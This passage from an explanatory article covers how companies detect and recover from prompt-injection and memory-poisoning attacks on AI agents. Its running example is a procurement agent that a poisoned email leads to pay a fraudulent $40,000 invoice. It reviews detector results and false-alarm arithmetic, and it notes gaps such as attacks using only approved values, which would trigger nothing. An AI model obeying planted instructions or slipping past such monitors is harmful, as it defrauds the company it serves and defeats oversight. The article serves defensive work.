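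Rassul and Rashid's system, AgentShield, gives an agent three fake tools and five fake credentials, and checks the values in its real tool calls against an approved list. On GPT-4o-mini, it detected 117 of 129 successful attacks (90.7%), with no false alarms in 485 normal runs. The approved list contributed most to detection, triggering 120 times, compared with 15 for the fake tools.

The system also caught all 125 attacks that the paper counts as successful against GPT-5-mini. Elsewhere the paper reports that no attack succeeded against that model in 512 runs, so the perfect score depends on what counts as success.

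Attackers who knew about the traps did no better against GPT-4o-mini, and the system caught all 43 successful attacks. On two open models it missed seven of 41, some because a model put spaces in a bank account number and the exact comparison failed. In another test, the malicious text warned agents that a tool was a trap, but they still called the fake tools 87 times.

Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack using approved tools, values and recipients would trigger nothing. The furniture fraud wouldn't have touched a decoy, so only the approved list could have stopped it.

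### Where did the text come from?

The fraud is much easier to spot if the company can trace the account number to a stranger's email. That requires a record of what the agent retrieved before it acted. The six agencies recommend logging the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved.

Many logs record only the agent's own tool calls, so they miss content that the harness inserts automatically. Leong found that a detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent looked up a poisoned memory through a tool, but none of 57 when the harness inserted the same kind of content automatically. The procurement agent's memory is also inserted automatically, so its tool log would show the payment but not the false record behind it. Common monitoring software can log automatic retrieval too, if the company switches this on.

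A memory lookup by an agent isn't enough to identify an attack. Leong found that between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model, showed the same pattern of a memory lookup followed by a message. In the preprint, Leong withdraws an earlier recommendation to use this pattern as a first filter, which makes the negative result more believable.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to action. The systems it reviewed also did not establish that an attacker couldn't alter their records.

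This table compares the measured rates. They come from research papers, not vendors' product claims, but researchers often test detectors of their own.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, decision trees, main dataset | 92.7% | 7.1% of sessions |
| Zavrak, same method, harder dataset | 64.3% | 27.4% of sessions |
| Leong, memory lookup before sending | 39 of 39 if the log records the lookup, 0 of 57 if not | 24.7–57.6% of harmless runs |
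| Rassul and Rashid, decoys and approved list | 90.7% of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 485 runs |

### 500,000 actions a day

Suppose a large company's agents carry out 500,000 actions a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 499,990 × 0.001 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 85 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten people. A detector that caught every attack would hardly change this, since it would produce 10 real alarms instead of 9.5. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 50 false alarms.

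A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is already optimistic. Most measured rates are far higher, and AgentShield's 485 test runs are too few to establish a rate that low. Rassul and Rashid's 95% interval for AgentShield extends to 0.79% per run. Matsuoka argues that researchers should report false alarms at realistic rates of attack. Leong does this and finds that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. Attacks in the 500,000-action example are 500 times rarer than that 1%.

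The company can change what the detector checks. Suppose each task has 20 actions, so there are 25,000 tasks a day, and five of those tasks contain two malicious actions each. Suppose also that only 10,000 of the day's actions move money, send data outside the company, delete something or change permissions, and that these include all 10 malicious ones.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
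|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged action | 500 | 9.5 of 10 actions | 2% |
| A task with at least one flagged action | 495 | 5 of 5 tasks | 1% |
| A task with at least two flagged actions | 5 | 4.5 of 5 tasks | 49% |
| A task that looks suspicious as a whole, at the same 95% and 0.1% | 25 | 4.75 of 5 tasks | 16% |
| A flagged action among the 10,000 consequential ones | 10 | 9.5 of 10 actions | 49% |

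Sorting the alarms by task helps very little, because the false alarms are scattered across tasks. With 20 chances for a mistake and a 0.1% error rate, about 2% of harmless tasks contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^20). Requiring two flagged actions per task works much better, but it would miss a task whose only malicious action is a single payment. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an unusual legitimate task might trigger several.

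Checking only consequential actions is the most promising change for the procurement company. It would produce about 20 alarms a day, and the finance system could hold each payment until someone had phoned the supplier. At 15 minutes each, the calls would take about five hours a day. The six agencies likewise suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

This approach would not catch the agent saving the false account number, because saving a note doesn't move money. The false-alarm rate may also be higher for consequential actions, because legitimate actions of this kind look most like attacks. At 5% instead of 0.1%, the company would again get 500 false alarms a day.

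### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Researchers have studied recovery far less than prevention. *Agents of Chaos* counted 452 safeguards in the research it reviewed. Fourteen were corrective, and only two dealt with recovery. Most advice on restoring agents therefore has little experimental support.

The company should first suspend the agent instance without deleting it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents' tools, also advises freezing queues and blocking outbound traffic. Otherwise, a payment that the agent has already requested might still go through. Matsuoka would also turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and make shared storage read-only. These steps work before anyone knows what the attacker altered. If the cause might be a shared model or skill, the company should restrict the other instances too.

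Next, it should revoke the agent's credentials, along with any others that the agent could read. Someone should then test the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong token, and an outsider used the one it had missed to publish a false release.

The company should preserve evidence before repairing the agent, because some of it disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranks the contents of a running machine's memory among the shortest-lived evidence, ahead of logs and saved records of tool calls. The company should copy the agent's long-term memory and workspace, and record hashes of its model, settings, skills, tool descriptions and hooks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises recording which data came from which before deleting anything, because a hasty repair can erase the only explanation of the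 incident.

The amount of evidence depends on the harness. A forensic study of OpenClaw, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), found tool calls and their results in session files, with separate records for scheduled jobs and sub-agents. One of the systems it compared with OpenClaw kept no structured record of tool calls. If the company rents its model, the weights and training history usually stay with the provider.

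Logs may also expire too soon. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), who drew on 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that a compromise planted gradually could go unrecognised for longer than that. They want incident reports to cover memory reads and writes and any delegation to other agents, details that the Act doesn't specifically require.

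### Finding the altered part

An investigator can start with the $40,000 payment and trace the account number back to a memory entry, and from there to an email. If the log doesn't show which entry led to the payment, software may help. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a tool that identifies the text most responsible for a model's output. In a test, a healthcare agent had three malicious records planted in its memory and retrieved 50 records at a time. The tool found the malicious records with high precision, and removing them stopped the attack.

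The investigator could also run a copy of the agent with a fake payment system and give it the same invoice several times, changing one part of the agent each time. If the agent pays the right account when its memory is emptied but still pays the wrong one when only its model is replaced, the fault is probably in its memory.

Finding one altered part doesn't rule out others. A compromise can survive in at least eight places.

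| Place | What might remain | A repair that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A learnt backdoor | Wiping the memory |
| Long-term memory | The false account number | Replacing the model |
| Document store | A tampered supplier list | Wiping the memory |
| Skills and tools | A script that copies every email | Replacing the model |
| Settings | A start-up instruction or hook | Deleting past conversations |
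| Credentials | A stolen token that still works | Rebuilding the agent |
| Backups | An old copy of any altered part | Cleaning only the live system |
| Other agents | A false record they have copied | Rebuilding only the first agent |

Replacing the model may not fix the problem, even if the model seems to have made the mistake, because a new one would read the same false record and might well pay the same account. Deleting the malicious email fails for the same reason. Torres and colleagues found that the memory remains after the message that planted it is gone.

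### Rebuilding from a trusted state

Restoring a recent backup could bring the attack back. The false account number entered the agent's memory six weeks before the payment, so if the company keeps 30 daily backups, all of them would contain it. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing memory from records that show where each entry came from, instead of restoring the whole database. The company could then drop everything that came from outside emails and keep what employees had told the agent. It would reinstall skills from approved versions and check start-up files and hooks individually.

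Even a clean backup can leave an agent insecure. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that software can restore every saved part correctly even though the relationships that made those parts safe no longer hold. For example, a restored agent might rely on an approval that a manager has since withdrawn.

Restoring an agent doesn't undo what it did to the outside world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes compensating actions in its definition of rollback. For the furniture fraud, that means asking the bank to recall the money. The company must also make sure an agent restored to its state before the payment doesn't treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again.

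The last step is to check every agent and shared store that the compromised agent wrote to after the malicious email arrived. A contracts agent may have copied the false account number, or a reporting agent may have summarised it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* judges a rollback by whether it repaired all the affected copies and descendants that investigators found. It also asks for a list of the places they couldn't inspect. Until those checks are complete, a clean agent shouldn't synchronise with the others, because they could reinfect it.

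The company can then return the agent's access in stages, starting with test tasks. The furniture invoice would make a good permanent test.

### How this differs from other incidents

If a company suspected a human clerk of fraud, it would suspend her access and preserve her files, then ask her what happened. An agent can also give an explanation, but it comes from the same model and memory that caused the fraud, so investigators shouldn't treat it as testimony. Unlike with a clerk, they can copy the agent and rerun the fraud a hundred times. A new agent instance, unlike a new clerk, will inherit its predecessor's false beliefs if it loads the same memory.

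Technicians can often clean up an infected computer by wiping the disk, reinstalling the software and searching other machines for the same malicious file. If an agent's memory is poisoned, though, a search for the exact text may miss copies that a memory system has reworded. Wiping the company's own computer also wouldn't affect any parts of the agent that run elsewhere, such as a hosted model, an online memory service or a supplier's MCP server.
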